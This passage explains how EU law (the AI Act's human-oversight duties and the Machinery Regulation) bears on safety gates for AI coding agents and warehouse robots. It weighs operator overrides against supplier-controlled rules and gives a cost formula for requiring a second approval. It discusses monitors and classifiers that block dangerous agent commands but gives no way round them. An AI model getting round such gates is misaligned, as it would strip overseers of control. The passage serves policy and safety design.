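Neither of the two main EU laws on this subject, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, requires a separate monitor without learned components.

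Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to trust them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the systems, and keep their logs for at least six months.

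Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays both until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, gives the original deadline for the Annex III uses as August 2026. Systems already in use before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The engineer's coding agent would probably never fall under either article, because Annex III doesn't list tidying a software company's database.

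Both articles focus mainly on human oversight. In Anthropic's trial, people who had to approve commands stopped far fewer of the dangerous ones than the classifier did. A company could use a gate to help meet its duties, but it could also comply with trained staff and a stop button instead. If the supplier's instructions require the gate to stay on, switching it off would arguably breach Article 26.

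The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closer to requiring protection from operators' mistakes. It covers the warehouse robot but not the coding agent, and most of it applies from January 20, 2027. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and operators must not be able to change settings in ways that could create a hazard. Reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation either. A manufacturer that expects workers to overload a robot would have to design for that, perhaps with a sensor that lowers the top speed under a heavy load. The machine must also keep a log of interventions in its safety software for five years.

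The regulation does not require fixed rules, though. Its definition of a safety component includes software, and its examples include components that use machine learning. According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The testing company Intertek (2025) interprets that phrase to include models that a manufacturer trains and then freezes. A manufacturer of a fixed-logic safety unit can generally do the assessment itself if it follows the relevant European standards, which makes a rule-based monitor easier to certify.

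The July 2026 amendments also changed how AI rules apply to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the AI Act's technical requirements will no longer apply to machines directly, and that the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. A warehouse that runs the robots will therefore not take on those duties by this route, though ordinary workplace safety law still applies to it.

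### The case for leaving control with operators

Suppose the warehouse robot pins a worker's arm against a rack. A monitor that blocks all movement within a metre of a person would also block the movement needed to free the arm. If the manufacturer alone could change the rule, the worker would stay pinned until it did. People who write rules can't foresee every emergency, and the people at the scene usually know most about what is happening.

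One reply is to plan for a restricted override, like a machine's set-up mode. The Machinery Regulation allows such modes, normally on the further conditions that selecting one switches off every other mode and that touching a sensor cannot start a dangerous movement. A colleague could use such a mode to back the robot away slowly. In software, the time-limited mode for a midnight migration could serve the same purpose if it also required a written reason and immediately alerted another team.

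A log or an alert doesn't prevent the harm, however. An engineer who names the wrong database in an emergency will lose it just the same, and one who is leaving the company may not care about the log. A second person could have to release the command. If q is the share of override requests that are mistakes, r the share of mistakes the second person catches, L the loss from a mistake and w the cost of waiting, a second approval is worthwhile if

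q × r × L > w

If one deletion request in 20 is a mistake and a colleague catches half of those, requiring the colleague's approval is worthwhile only if a mistaken deletion would do more than 40 times as much harm as the wait. A half-hour delay to a migration easily meets that condition. A delay may not meet it while an attacker is copying customer records, since every minute exposes more of them. But the engineer can stop the attacker by taking the database offline. That is reversible, so the gate can let one person do it alone and still require a second person for the deletion.

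Operators also have local knowledge that a supplier lacks. The market access rule allows for this in one case. A broker's customer may itself be a broker that knows the final investor better, including whether that investor is barred from trading a particular share. The first broker may then delegate specific regulatory checks to that customer by written contract, after a thorough review. It remains responsible for those checks and may never delegate the credit and size limits. The engineer's company and its cloud provider could divide the work in a similar way. The company would list its test databases, since the provider can't know which they are, and the provider would protect all the others.

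The objection about suppliers' power is harder to answer. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could postpone new versions of CrowdStrike's software but not this kind of update. A supplier that controls the gate rules for thousands of companies could stop legitimate work at all of them with one bad rule. It could also use its rules for commercial advantage, such as by classifying data exports to a competitor as unsafe.

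US brokerage rules address part of this problem. A broker may use an exchange's software to block orders, but FINRA criticises brokers that let the exchange set the thresholds without their input. For AI agents, a supplier could enforce a short, published set of minimum rules for irreversible actions, let customers add stricter ones, and give them time to test any change. Railway's 48-hour delay is close to such a minimum rule, and Railway can apply it without judging why anyone wants the data deleted.
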